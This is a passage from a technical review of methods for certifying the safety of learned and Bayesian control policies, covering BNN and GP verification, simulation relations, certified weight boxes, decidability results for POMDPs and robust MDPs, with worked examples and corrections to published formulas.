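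Part of the improvement comes from choosing actions that are easier to prove safe. The clearest evidence is from the 2021 experiments, where a simulated hovercraft succeeded in all 100 test runs both before and after synthesis, but its average bound rose from 0.668 to 0.971. A low bound before synthesis may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than the policy's flaws. In another 2021 experiment, the bound was zero behind an obstacle, even though simulated runs from there reached the goal safely.

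The averages for the synthesised policies are higher than the formula seems to allow. On the first layout, the average over all cells is 0.789 and 80.8% of cells are certified, which implies an average of 0.976 among the certified cells. But a cell one step from the goal can have a value of at most 0.961, so at least 40% of the certified cells would have to lie inside the goal, which seems unlikely. The synthesis algorithm, as printed, leaves out the noise factor, which may explain the high averages. If the experiments left it out too, these numbers are not sound bounds, and the policies would need to be certified again with the full formula.

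Deeper networks are harder to certify. With 12 units per layer and all other settings equal, the average bound was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.867 and increased the running time by half, so much of the apparent effect of depth came from using too few samples. Wicker and colleagues also mention bounds by Berrada and co-authors (2021) that are tighter than those from interval arithmetic, but the time to compute them grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

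### Why the grid limits the method

With m divisions for each of n state variables, the verifier updates mⁿ cells at each of N steps, so the work grows as N·mⁿ. Synthesis multiplies this by the number of actions.

For the first layout, the policy's grid had 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 = 30,625 cells. If certification used the same grid, it made about 1.5 million updates in its 6 hours. A drone has about 12 state variables (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates), and dividing each into ten parts gives a trillion cells. At the same speed, certifying 50 steps would take about 22,000 years. A policy that acts on camera images would be even harder to certify this way, since each pixel would be a state variable.

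The published results for larger systems cover only one step. The 2021 paper reports a bound for a simulated car with 25 variables, but only for the property that the next action does not move the car away from the goal. The later paper tests a similar property with up to 48 variables and gets a bound of about 0.5. If the noise acts on all 48, the noise factor alone limits the bound to 0.617, so interval arithmetic caused the smaller part of the loss. These tests show that the treatment of the network scales reasonably well. The grid is the obstacle for larger systems, and a better method of propagating bounds through a BNN would not remove it.

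### From a Gaussian process to an interval MDP

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, start from a GP and build a finite model that existing software can check. They assume that an unknown function f determines the next state and that the measurements of it are noisy. They fit a separate GP for each action and each state variable, then use a theorem that limits the error of the GP's mean μ in terms of its standard deviation σ:

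|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ

The multiplier β grows as δ shrinks. It also depends on the measurement noise, on how much the data can reveal about f, and on a constant B that limits how large and irregular f can be. The theorem does not assume that f was drawn from the GP prior, but it does require the designer to supply B. If B is too small, none of the later results are guaranteed. The probability in the theorem is over the noise in the data, so it describes repeated datasets, not the posterior.

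The next step turns these errors into transition probabilities. Suppose there is one state variable, and the GP's mean maps every state in a cell to between 1.2 and 1.3. The cell from 1 to 1.5 contains this range with 0.2 to spare on both sides. If the theorem guarantees that the error is below 0.2 with probability 0.98, the probability of moving to that cell is between 0.98 and 1, and the probability of moving to the next cell, from 1.5 to 2, is between 0 and 0.02. If the mean's range were 1.45 to 1.55 instead, it would cross the border between the cells, and both intervals would be 0 to 1, which gives no information. Smaller cells make such crossings less damaging.

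The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to within an interval. A model checker works backward from the goal as before, but at each step it assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose the cart in the middle cell has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 of reaching the dock, 0.05 to 0.3 of sliding to the start and 0 to 0.1 of falling into a newly dug pit. These outcomes have values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The checker first gives every outcome its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to each one's maximum. This gives 0.7 for the dock, 0.2 for the start and 0.1 for the pit, so the lower bound is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. Assigning the remaining probability to the best outcomes first gives an upper bound of 0.95.

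With both a lower and an upper bound, a cell can pass, fail or remain undecided. This cell passes if the requirement is 0.75, fails if it is 0.97, and is undecided if it is 0.9. Wicker and colleagues' method gives only a lower bound, so it can't distinguish a dangerous cell from one that is hard to analyse.

The checker also multiplies the interval probabilities across time steps, as if the GP's error changed randomly at each one. Its result can therefore be too optimistic, for the same reason that a resampled average can.

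All of Jackson and colleagues' examples have two state variables. In one, they checked whether a linear system has at least a 95% probability of reaching a target before entering a forbidden region. With 100 data points, they could decide this for some cells. With 2,000, the undecided area was close to the one they found when the dynamics were known. The largest example, a nonlinear system, used 16,384 cells and took 91.2 hours on an eight-core computer.

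Most of that time went into building the model. In a smaller example with 1,601 cells, finding the range of the GP's mean and error in each cell took 482 seconds, computing the transition intervals took 20 seconds, and model checking took 0.2 seconds. The method takes longer as data accumulate, and extra data can loosen the computed bounds unless the search inside each cell becomes finer.

This version can be used to verify a system but not to design a policy for it. Jackson and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds whatever actions the policy takes, because their policies receive only noisy measurements, which are not enough to determine with certainty which cell the system is in.

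### One controller for many related models

Engineers often know the form of the equations and lack only the coefficients. Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Formal Synthesis of Unknown Systems via Robust Simulation Relations*, use this knowledge. Their systems have the form

x′ = θᵀ f(x, u) + noise

where f is a known list of functions of the state x and control input u, the noise is Gaussian with known covariance, and θ holds the unknown coefficients. Bayesian linear regression gives an exact Gaussian posterior for θ. The researchers take its mean as a nominal model and an ellipsoid around the mean as a credible set, which contains, say, 90% of the posterior.

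They then design a controller for the nominal model and prove that it also works for every other model in the set. For a given state and input, two models predict the same Gaussian noise around different means. If the means are d standard deviations apart, the two bell curves overlap with a total probability of 1 − δ, where

δ = 1 − 2Φ(−d/2)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. One can pair up the noise in the two models so that both land in exactly the same state with probability 1 − δ. As long as they do, whatever the controller achieves in the nominal model it also achieves in the other. A gap of 0.1 standard deviations gives δ = 0.04, and a gap of 1 gives 0.38. This guaranteed similarity between two models is called a simulation relation.

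The backward recursion runs on the nominal model and subtracts δ at every step. If δ is 0.04, six steps can subtract up to 0.24 in total. Because δ depends on the state and the input, the recursion uses a separate value for each combination instead of the largest value everywhere. More data shrink the credible set, which reduces every δ. A second simulation relation covers the error from dividing the nominal model into cells, and the errors of the two relations add up.

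If the recursion returns a success probability of S, the controller succeeds with probability at least S in every model in the credible set. The fixed-model average is then at least S(1 − α), where α is the posterior probability outside the set. With S at 0.95 and α at 10%, this bound is 0.855.

The published formula for the credible set appears to contain a mistake. It scales the ellipsoid by the number of state variables, but the size should depend on the number of unknown coefficients. In an example with two state variables and eight coefficients, the set would hold about 67% of the posterior instead of 90%, and the correct ellipsoid would be 20% wider in every direction. The fix is easy, but it would lower the certified probabilities somewhat.

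That example is a delivery task in which an agent has to collect a parcel in one region and take it to another. If it enters a third region on the way, it loses the parcel and has to collect a new one. A reach-avoid specification on positions alone cannot express this, because the right action depends on whether the agent is carrying a parcel. Schön and colleagues represent the task as a three-state automaton and run the recursion on pairs of cell and automaton state. In 100 simulated runs from one starting point, the controller completed 99 deliveries.

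Their largest system is a model of a building with seven state variables, where the controller has to keep one zone within half a degree of 20 °C for six time steps. They reduced the model to two variables, using another simulation relation to account for the error from the reduction, and then divided those two variables into nine million cells. The whole calculation used a million data points and took less than 100 seconds on one processor core.

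They estimate that the GP method would need more than 68 trillion transitions for the same building and 500 terabytes to store them. At the measured speed of 3.6 transitions per second, computing them would take about 600,000 years. These figures are extrapolated, since nobody could run the GP method at that size. The comparison is also uneven, because the simulation method was given the form of the equations and 40 of the 56 coefficients, while a GP has to learn the whole function.

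The method also works only if noise acts on every state variable whose equation is uncertain, because it absorbs errors in the coefficients by shifting the noise. In many mechanical models, position changes according to velocity and has no noise of its own. The missing noise is harmless if the position equation is known, but the method fails if that equation contains an unknown coefficient.

### Choosing between the methods

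| | BNN with weight boxes | GP with interval MDP | Simulation relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs besides data | Network architecture, prior on the weights, noise level | Covariance function, noise limit, constant B | Functions in the equations, noise covariance, prior on the coefficients |
| Guarantee | Lower bound on the resampled average | Lower and upper bound for each cell, if B is large enough | Lower bound for every model in a credible set |
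| Designs policies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest case with a reported running time | 4 state variables, 50 steps; 6 hours on 90 cores | 2 state variables; 91 hours on 8 cores | 7 state variables reduced to 2; under 100 seconds on 1 core |

When the system's equations are known, a simulation relation is the best choice because it gives the strongest guarantee of the three methods in the least time. The other two methods are for systems whose equations nobody can write down, and the choice between them depends on what the designer is willing to assume. The GP method does not need a correct prior, but it needs a trustworthy value for the constant B. The BNN method needs no such constant, but its certificate is valid only for the posterior that the training algorithm produced.

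Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, extend simulation relations to systems that have both random noise and disturbances known only to lie within a set. Their method averages over the noise and assumes the worst-case disturbance. A designer could use it for a vehicle that faces wind gusts with a known distribution and carries a load known only to within 50 kg. They tested it on a vehicle model with four state variables. Accurate models are often too complex for formal methods, so Schön, Haesaert and Soudjani (2025), in *Formal Control for Uncertain Systems via Contract-Based Probabilistic Surrogates*, look for simpler surrogate models that still support a guarantee.

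## Can a policy be certified if its weights are random or it keeps learning in use?

A verifier can certify a fixed policy against an uncertain model, but some Bayesian policies can choose different actions in the same state. A BNN controller does so because it draws its weights from a posterior, and a policy that updates a belief does so because its actions depend on what it has observed since it started. Random weights rule out an absolute guarantee unless the designer restricts the weights. Learning in use is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least over a limited number of steps.

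### Why Gaussian weights are unsafe by default

Suppose a machine's distance x from its track changes at each step according to

x′ = 1.2x − wx

where w is the controller's only weight. Without control the machine drifts away, and the term −wx pulls it back. It starts within 1 of the track, and any distance above 1.2 is unsafe. Training has produced a Gaussian posterior for w with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25.

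When w equals its mean, the distance shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at every step. If w is below 0.2, which has a probability of about 0.07% under the posterior, the distance grows at every step until the machine is unsafe. A narrower posterior would lower that probability, but not to zero, because every interval has positive probability under a Gaussian.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the same point about BNN policies in general. With Gaussian weights, the network's output is usually unbounded, so some draws produce an unsafe action. They also argue that a 99.9% guarantee is not enough for a vehicle built in the millions. In the example, if a million machines each drew one weight and kept it, almost 700 would eventually become unsafe.

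### A box of safe weights

Lechner and colleagues therefore restrict each weight to within a distance ε of its mean, though the controller may still draw new weights at every step. They also assume that the dynamics are known and free of noise. They then look for a safe positive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave while the weights stay within these limits. A system that starts in this set stays safe forever, whereas the reach-avoid bounds for BNN and GP models cover a limited number of steps.

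In the example, the distances up to 1 form such a set if w stays between 0.2 and 1.8, because each step then multiplies x by a number between −0.6 and 1. This box holds 99.86% of the posterior. The proof covers every sequence of weights from the box, so it works whether the controller draws w once or at every step, even though that choice can change an average greatly.

For larger systems, the algorithm trains a second, ordinary neural network g and takes the states where g(x) ≥ 0 as a candidate for the invariant set:

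1. Train g on a sample of starting states, labelled as inside, and unsafe states, labelled as outside. Optionally, add random states and label them by whether a simulated run from there becomes unsafe.
2. Use a constraint solver to search for a counterexample. This can be a starting state outside the candidate set, an unsafe state inside it, or a state inside it from which some weights in the box lead out.
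3. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the training data, retrain g and check again. If the solver proves that there is none, the set is a certificate.

After a success, the algorithm enlarges the box and continues from the current g. The controller then rejects any weights it draws outside the largest certified box.

The solver describes a single network evaluation exactly. Each unit has its own weights, so for a given input to a layer, the units' weighted sums can take any combination of values within their ranges. Interval arithmetic would discard the units' shared dependence on that input, but the solver preserves it. This requires solving a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which can become very slow for large networks.

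As printed, the algorithm returns "Unsafe" if it runs out of time, but this means only that it found no proof of safety. Lechner and colleagues leave proving a box unsafe to future work.

### What remains of the posterior

They tested the method on three small systems, using policies with a single hidden layer of 16 units. For each system, one policy had random weights only in its output layer, and another had them throughout. The table shows the largest box they could certify, in standard deviations (σ) of each weight. The last column is calculated from the network sizes, assuming the weights are independent Gaussians.

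| System | Random weights | Largest certified box | Time | Share of posterior in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 17 (output layer) | 2σ | 760 s | 45% |
| Unstable linear system | 65 (all) | 0.5σ | 96 s | about 10⁻²⁷ |
| Inverted pendulum | 17 (output layer) | 2σ | 40 s | 45% |
| Inverted pendulum | 65 (all) | 1.5σ | 877 s | 0.009% |
| Collision avoidance | 51 (output layer) | 2σ | 154 s | 9% |
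| Collision avoidance | 115 (all) | 1.5σ | 225 s | 0.000007% |

Without retraining on counterexamples, the search succeeded for only one of the six policies, and only with a box of 0.2σ. Neither collision-avoidance policy could be certified without the random states labelled by simulation. The pendulum was modelled with piecewise linear dynamics so that the solver could handle it, and the proof applies to that model, not to a real pendulum.

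A box of 1.5σ contains very little of the posterior when a policy has many weights. Each of the pendulum policy's 65 weights falls inside its interval with probability 87%, but all of them do so in only about one draw in 11,000, and a typical draw has eight or nine weights outside. The controller can avoid rejecting thousands of draws by truncating each weight's distribution separately, which gives the same result if the weights are independent.

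The larger problem is that the controller no longer samples from the full posterior. Truncation at 1.5σ reduces each weight's standard deviation to 74% of its original value, and truncation at 0.5σ to 28%. Engineers often measure uncertainty by how much sampled networks disagree, and networks sampled from the truncated posterior would disagree too little. Engineers can keep the full posterior to measure uncertainty and use the truncated one to choose actions. If the box is very small, they might as well use the mean weights, which the same proof covers.

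Random weights are more useful during training, when the controller has to explore. Lechner and colleagues sketch a method in which the controller explores with weights from the certified box. After each update, the training algorithm moves the mean weights back into that box, so the policy with the new means is already certified, and the verifier can look for a new box around them. Their experiments do not test this method.

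### Simulated guarantees for a driving controller

A constraint solver needs equations for everything between one state and the next. If the policy acts on camera images, that includes equations for how the road looks from every position. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, avoid needing these equations by running a BNN controller many times in the CARLA driving simulator and counting how often the car stays safe for a fixed period.

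They choose the number of runs n in advance from the inequality

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

which ensures that the measured frequency is within θ of the true probability, except with probability γ. For an error of 0.05 and γ of 5%, this requires 738 runs. For an error of 0.001 it requires 1.8 million. The formula is wasteful for a controller that almost never fails. If about 3,000 runs all end safely, an exact calculation already shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. But no number of runs can show that it is zero, or that the car will remain safe after the simulated period.

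The controller divides steering angles into classes and picks the class that is most likely under the posterior. Its policy is therefore deterministic, because it does not act on a random draw of its weights. Picking the most likely class also avoids a problem with averaging the angles. In an example from Michelmore and colleagues, the posterior is evenly split between steering left and right around an obstacle, so the average angle points straight at it.

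They compared three ways of approximating the posterior on a roundabout, after training in clear weather at noon:

| Method | Probability of staying within the safe boundaries, all weathers (±0.05) |
|---|---|
| Variational inference (fits a Gaussian to the posterior) | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (samples the posterior) | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (switches units off at random) | 0.58 |

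A more accurate posterior over the weights doesn't necessarily make a safer controller. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo converges to the exact posterior as it draws more samples, yet the simpler variational method produced a safer controller, which Michelmore and colleagues attribute to the wide variance of the Monte Carlo posterior. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and it scored 0.87 across the test conditions without rain. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on how many rainy runs the test includes, and the statistical guarantee holds only for the mix of conditions the tester chose.

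The posterior proved more useful as a warning signal. At each step, the system measures the share of sampled networks whose outputs agree with the chosen steering angle. If agreement falls below 70%, the car slows down and alerts the operator, and below 60% it brakes and hands over control. Another warning uses a different measure of uncertainty. When the car faced an unfamiliar obstacle, these warnings raised the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.00 to 0.90. In the situation the controller had been trained for, the car never stopped to request help. The designers set the thresholds after observing how uncertainty rose near the obstacle, so the warnings may work less well on other kinds of obstacle.

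### Bounds for policies with random actions

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds for another kind of random policy. Their networks have fixed weights but output a probability for each action, and the controller samples its action from them. The dynamics are again known and deterministic.

The verifier groups states into regions and computes the lowest and highest probability that the policy chooses each action in each region. If these are too far apart, it splits the region. It then builds an interval MDP by computing where each action can lead. Solving this MDP for the worst case gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a given number of steps.

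The bounds depend strongly on the shapes of the regions and on how finely the verifier splits them. In a cruise-control task with a horizon of seven steps, they ranged from 0.62 after 29 minutes to 0.031 after 152 minutes. In a task where a paddle must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, the verifier obtained a bound of 0.63 with rectangular regions, but with octagons it proved in about the same time that failure was impossible. For an inverted pendulum, it took about 70 minutes to obtain a bound of 0.057 over six steps. These horizons were typically the longest that the verifier could handle within three hours.

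The printed formula for the highest probability of an action must contain an error. It should combine that action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others, but it uses 1 − l in place of each lowest score l. If one action's score lies between 2 and 3 and the only other action's score lies between 0 and 1, the correct upper bound on the first action's probability is 0.953, but the printed formula gives 0.881. A bound that is too low could make the certificate unsound, so anyone who implements the method from the paper should correct the formula.

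The same approach could in principle cover a BNN policy that draws new weights at every step. Such a policy also has a probability for each action in each state, which is the share of the posterior that would choose that action. The verifier would need bounds on that share over a whole region of states. The approach would not work for a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them, because that single draw determines all its actions and the steps are not independent.

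### A learning policy is a fixed function of its history

A verifier can analyse a belief-updating policy before anyone uses it, even though nobody knows in advance what the policy will learn. Its designer fixes the prior, the update rule and the decision rule before the first move, and together these determine an action for every possible history.

For example, suppose the cart on the ramp has slid once in twelve test moves on the new lane, so the mean of q is 1/7, or 0.143. The cart takes the new lane whenever the mean is below 0.15 and the old lane otherwise, and it keeps updating the mean as it drives. A climb lowers the mean, while a slide raises it well above 0.15. The policy therefore uses the new lane until its first slide and the old lane from then on. The cart can succeed by climbing twice, or by climbing, sliding back and climbing twice in the old lane, so its probability of success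 is

(1−q)² + q(1−q) × 0.85²

This is at least 0.8 for every q up to 0.162, a range that contains 65% of the posterior. The average over the posterior is 0.825, slightly better than 0.823 for the best policy that ignores new results. If q can be as high as 0.5, the worst case is 0.43. A learning policy thus supports the same kinds of safety claim as a fixed one.

The cart chooses its lane from the counts alone, but the probability of each slide depends on the true q. In general, the verifier tracks pairs of physical state and belief, and for each candidate model it takes the transition probabilities from that model. Using the belief's predictive probabilities instead would average the result over the posterior, and that average can be acceptable even when the policy is dangerous under one of the models.

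### What an algorithm can decide

If the prior covers a finite list of candidate models, learning to control the system is a POMDP whose hidden part, which model is true, never changes. With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories and therefore finitely many deterministic policies. An algorithm can compare all of these policies to find the one with the highest average success, and the only obstacle is computing time.

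*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable for general POMDPs. This means no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs.

This result concerns the search for a policy. Checking a given policy is easier if it has finite memory, because the policy and the POMDP then form a finite Markov chain. A policy that stores its belief as counts needs unlimited memory, since the counts can grow forever. If the designer freezes the belief after, say, 1,000 observations, the memory is finite and the verifier can check the policy over an unlimited horizon, although the chain may be very large.

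The search also becomes easier when the hidden part never changes. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies the problem of finding a single policy that works in every MDP in a finite set. The MDPs share the same states, and one of them is the true one. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) use two card games to explain what a policy can achieve in this setting.

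In one game, a standard deck is missing one card. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle any number of times, then must name the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 looks on average, wins with probability 1. Each new card reduces the probability of one candidate model to exactly zero, until only one remains.

In the other game, the deck contains a duplicate of one card, and the player has to name it. Any card can appear in any candidate deck, so no observation rules out a deck. With enough looks, the player can guess the most frequent card and win with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but never equal to 1. Most physical unknowns are like the duplicate card, so no number of clean climbs can prove that q is 0.1 rather than 0.3.

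The table compares the difficulty of three questions, using results that Chatterjee and colleagues prove or cite.

| Question | Finite set of fixed models | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy succeed with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete for reaching a goal |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to 1? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| What is the best achievable probability, to a chosen precision? | Solvable in double exponential space | Undecidable |

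PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and the known algorithms for them can take exponential time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) covers the question in the first row for a broad class of tasks without a time limit.

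If the number of models is fixed, an algorithm can answer the question in the second row in polynomial time. This may be practical for an engineer who considers three possible loads, but probably not for one who represents a posterior by 500 sampled models. Finding the best probability is NP-hard even with two models, and double exponential space exceeds any computer's memory for all but tiny problems. These results don't cover a continuous posterior, such as the one for q.

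If the hidden state has a prior, the right-hand questions are about average success, whereas success in a multiple-environment MDP means success in every model. The two criteria agree on whether a policy succeeds with probability 1, as long as the prior gives every model some probability, because the average can be 1 only if the policy succeeds with probability 1 in every model. Below 1, the criteria can differ even on which kinds of policy are best. Suppose there are two buttons, and in each of two models a different one is correct. With equal prior probabilities, every policy has an average success of 0.5. A policy that always presses the same button has a worst case of 0, but one that tosses a coin achieves 0.5 in both models. Chatterjee and colleagues note that randomisation is necessary in general when the best achievable probability is below 1.

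### Planning a task with an unknown model

Hau and Abate developed a planner for linear temporal logic tasks in an unknown MDP. Their method first turns the task into an automaton, a small machine whose state records how much of the task the agent has completed. If a robot must visit three places in order, the automaton changes state after each visit. If the robot enters a forbidden cell, the automaton moves to a state from which success is impossible.

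The planner then works in the product of the BAMDP and this automaton. Each state of the product consists of the physical state, the belief and the automaton state.

The product is too large to build in full, so the planner extends BAMCP's tree search and creates states only as it reaches them. Each simulation also updates the automaton state, and stops with a value of 0 if it reaches a state from which the task can no longer be completed. The agent receives a reward for completing the task and a smaller one for progress towards it.

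The printed definition of a hopeless state describes a group of automaton states that can all reach one another and do not include all the accepting ones. It must also require that no transition leads out of the group. Without that condition, a robot that has not yet reached its first goal would often already be in a hopeless state.

Hau and Abate compared their planner with a method that learns by trial and error without a model. On a slippery grid of 100 cells, they measured how often the trained agents completed the task:

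| Task | Bayesian planner | Model-free method | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal | 99.33% | 98.11% | 200 and 200 |
| Reach two goals in order, avoid unsafe cells | 99.41% | 96.78% | 75 and 125 |
| Reach three goals in order | 99.81% | 99.50% | 75 and 125 |

On the three-goal task, ordinary BAMCP, which does not track the automaton state, succeeded in 7.84% of runs after the same 75 episodes. Without the rewards for progress, the new planner reached 5.67% by that point and needed 175 episodes to converge. The new planner's main advantage over the model-free method is faster learning, since their final success rates differ little.

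These percentages are frequencies from test runs in one environment, so none of them is a certificate. The planner searches for the policy with the highest average probability of success over the posterior, but it proves nothing about the policy it finds. Even a perfect planner could choose a policy that violates a safety requirement. Suppose one model has probability 0.99 and another 0.01. A policy that always succeeds in the likely model and never in the unlikely one has an average of 0.99, so the planner would choose it over a policy that succeeds with probability 0.98 in both. Only the second policy meets a requirement of at least 0.95 in every model.

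Hau and Abate also tested a cautious version on the task with unsafe cells. If the learned model predicts too high a risk that the chosen action will enter an unsafe cell on the next step, the agent takes the planner's second choice instead. The average number of violations over 40 training episodes fell modestly, from 21.5 to 18.7, with a spread between runs of about 2.6 in both cases. The published procedure does not check whether the second choice is any safer, and a one-step check cannot detect an action that leads to a trap two steps later.

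### Checking the update and the planner

A certificate for a learning policy also has to cover the program that computes the belief. Suppose the cart's software mistakenly records climbs in the old lane as climbs in the new one. After one slide in eight tests, the mean of q is 0.2 and the cart stays in the old lane. Four climbs there would lower the recorded mean to 0.143, and the cart would switch to the new lane without having learned anything about it. The decision rule would be working as designed, so a verifier that analysed only the rule could not find this error.

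Some errors in an update are easy to test for. If the system's unknowns are fixed, the same transitions should give the same belief in any order, whether they are processed one at a time or together. With Dirichlet counters, the update is a single addition, which is simple enough to verify as ordinary software.

Hau and Abate's method for continuous systems trains several neural networks as candidate models and multiplies each network's probability by the likelihood it gave to the latest observation. The printed formula does not then divide by the total, so the probabilities no longer add up to 1. An implementation that followed the formula literally could eventually round every probability to zero. With five equally likely networks that all give each observation a likelihood of 0.01, this would happen after 162 observations in standard double-precision arithmetic.

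Dividing by the total at every step prevents this, but a single model's probability can still be rounded to zero. No later evidence can then raise it, although exact Bayesian updating would allow it to recover. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not apply to such a program. The programmer can store logarithms of the probabilities, which removes most of the danger, or the verifier can include a bound on the rounding error.

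Approximate planning creates a similar gap between the policy in the proof and the policy in use. In practice, BAMCP stops after a limited number of simulations, so it sometimes picks a different action from the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose a verifier has certified the Bayes-optimal policy over T steps, and the planner departs from it with probability at most ε in every situation it can reach. The probability of success then falls by at most Tε. If ε is 0.1% and T is 50, that is at most five percentage points.

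Establishing ε is difficult. Repeating the search at a few beliefs, as Guez and colleagues did, measures the error rate only at those beliefs, and the rate can be high even with many simulations when two actions have nearly equal values. Choosing the wrong one lowers the average reward only slightly, but one of the two may be much riskier in a particular model.

For small problems, the designer can run the planner in advance for every belief the system can reach, store the chosen actions in a table or finite-state controller, and verify this stored policy, which is exactly the one the system will run. When there are too many beliefs to list, the planner has to run while the system operates, and the designer can instead verify a shield that blocks any unsafe action the planner chooses.

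## Can a policy be certified for every model the data leave plausible?

A designer can collect every model that the data leave plausible and prove that the policy is safe in all of them, rather than relying on an average over models. For a system with finitely many states, this takes little more than transition counts and a modified form of ordinary planning. The hard part is choosing the set, which must be large enough to contain the true model but small enough that a useful policy can be proved safe in every model it contains.

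### Planning against the worst model

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of possible distributions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with a historical dataset. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case result across the possible models.

Suppose that each state s and action a has its own set 𝒫(s, a), and that the worst distribution in one set can occur together with the worst distribution in any other. The best guaranteed probability of reaching a goal then follows from a recursion called robust value iteration:

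V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_k(s′)

V_k is the value with k steps left and is always 1 in the goal. The recursion works because lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of s. The worst model for s therefore combines the worst values of all later states with the worst distribution for leaving s. In an interval MDP, the checker finds that distribution as in the GP method, by giving the worst outcomes as much probability as the intervals allow. If the value is instead a probability of failure, the recursion takes the minimum over actions and the maximum over distributions.

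### From counts to a worst-case failure probability

For example, suppose a pump is normal, worn or failed at the start of each week. A normal pump may become worn during the week. A crew services a worn pump, which either returns to normal or fails. The logs cover 60 weeks that began with a normal pump and 30 that began with a worn one. With uniform priors, they give these posteriors:

| Unknown probability | Count | Posterior mean | 97.5% credible interval |
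|---|---|---|---|
| A normal pump becomes worn | 6 of 60 | 0.113 | 0.041 to 0.218 |
| A worn pump fails | 1 of 30 | 0.063 | 0.005 to 0.189 |

Each interval misses 2.5% of the posterior, so together they contain both unknowns with a probability of at least 95%. Failure is most likely when both probabilities are at their upper limits. The recursion for the probability F_k of failing within k weeks is then

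F_k(normal) = 0.218 F_{k−1}(worn) + 0.782 F_{k−1}(normal)

F_k(worn) = 0.189 + 0.811 F_{k−1}(normal)

| Weeks | Starting from normal | Starting from worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.249 |

In every model in the set, a normal pump therefore has at most a 10.6% chance of failing within four weeks. The same calculation with the posterior means gives 2.0%. The 5% posterior probability that the true model lies outside the set does not grow with the number of weeks, because the true model is either in the set for the whole run or outside it for the whole run.

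The recursion can also choose between actions. Suppose a new way of servicing the pump has had no failures in 15 attempts. Its posterior mean of 0.059 is slightly better than the old method's, but the upper limit of its interval is 0.240. A planner that uses posterior means would switch to the new method, but the robust planner would keep the old one until more data arrive.

The 10.6% figure is more cautious than a 95% claim requires. Integrating over the posterior gives a failure probability below about 4.9% in 95% of models. The intervals form a rectangle whose worst case is the corner where both unknowns take their upper limits. The posterior probability that both exceed those limits is only 0.016%.

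### What joint coverage costs

The more transitions are unknown, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses the true value. If k intervals each contain 95% of their own posterior and the posteriors are independent, all k intervals contain the true values with probability 0.95ᵏ. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error probability equally among the intervals. The table shows how wide each interval must then be if the posteriors are Gaussian.

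| Unknown transitions | All correct if each covers 95% | Half-width needed for 95% joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.96 standard deviations |
| 10 | 60% | 2.81 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.48 |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 4.06 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 5.45 |

The intervals widen slowly as the number of unknown transitions grows. A system with 1,000 unknown transitions needs about 4.3 times as many observations of each transition as a system with only one to get equally narrow intervals. Collecting enough observations can be a bigger problem than this widening, because a large system may visit some states only a few times. If the data contain no example of an action in some state, an interval learned without a prior for that action runs from 0 to 1.

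### When states share an unknown

The recursion assumes that the worst distributions in different states can occur together. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this property, called rectangularity, as statistical independence between the parameters. The assumption suits the pump, where wear and failed servicing are unrelated. But a single unknown, such as the weather or the quality of a radio channel, often affects many states.

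Treating a shared unknown as separate ones doesn't always change the result. The new lane's slide probability q applies in both the start cell and the middle cell of the ramp, but the highest q is the worst in both, so the rectangular calculation gives the right answer.

The rectangular calculation overstates the worst-case risk when the same parameter value helps in one state and hurts in another. Suppose a drone flies along a valley and back. On both legs, the wind blows from the east with the same unknown probability θ, between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise from the west. An east wind is a headwind on the way out, a west wind is a headwind on the way back, and each headwind has a 10% chance of draining the battery. For any single θ, the drone fails with a probability of at most 9.8%. The rectangular calculation uses θ = 0.8 on the way out and θ = 0.2 on the way back, which gives 15.4%. This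 bound is sound but loose, because θ cannot have both values in the same valley.

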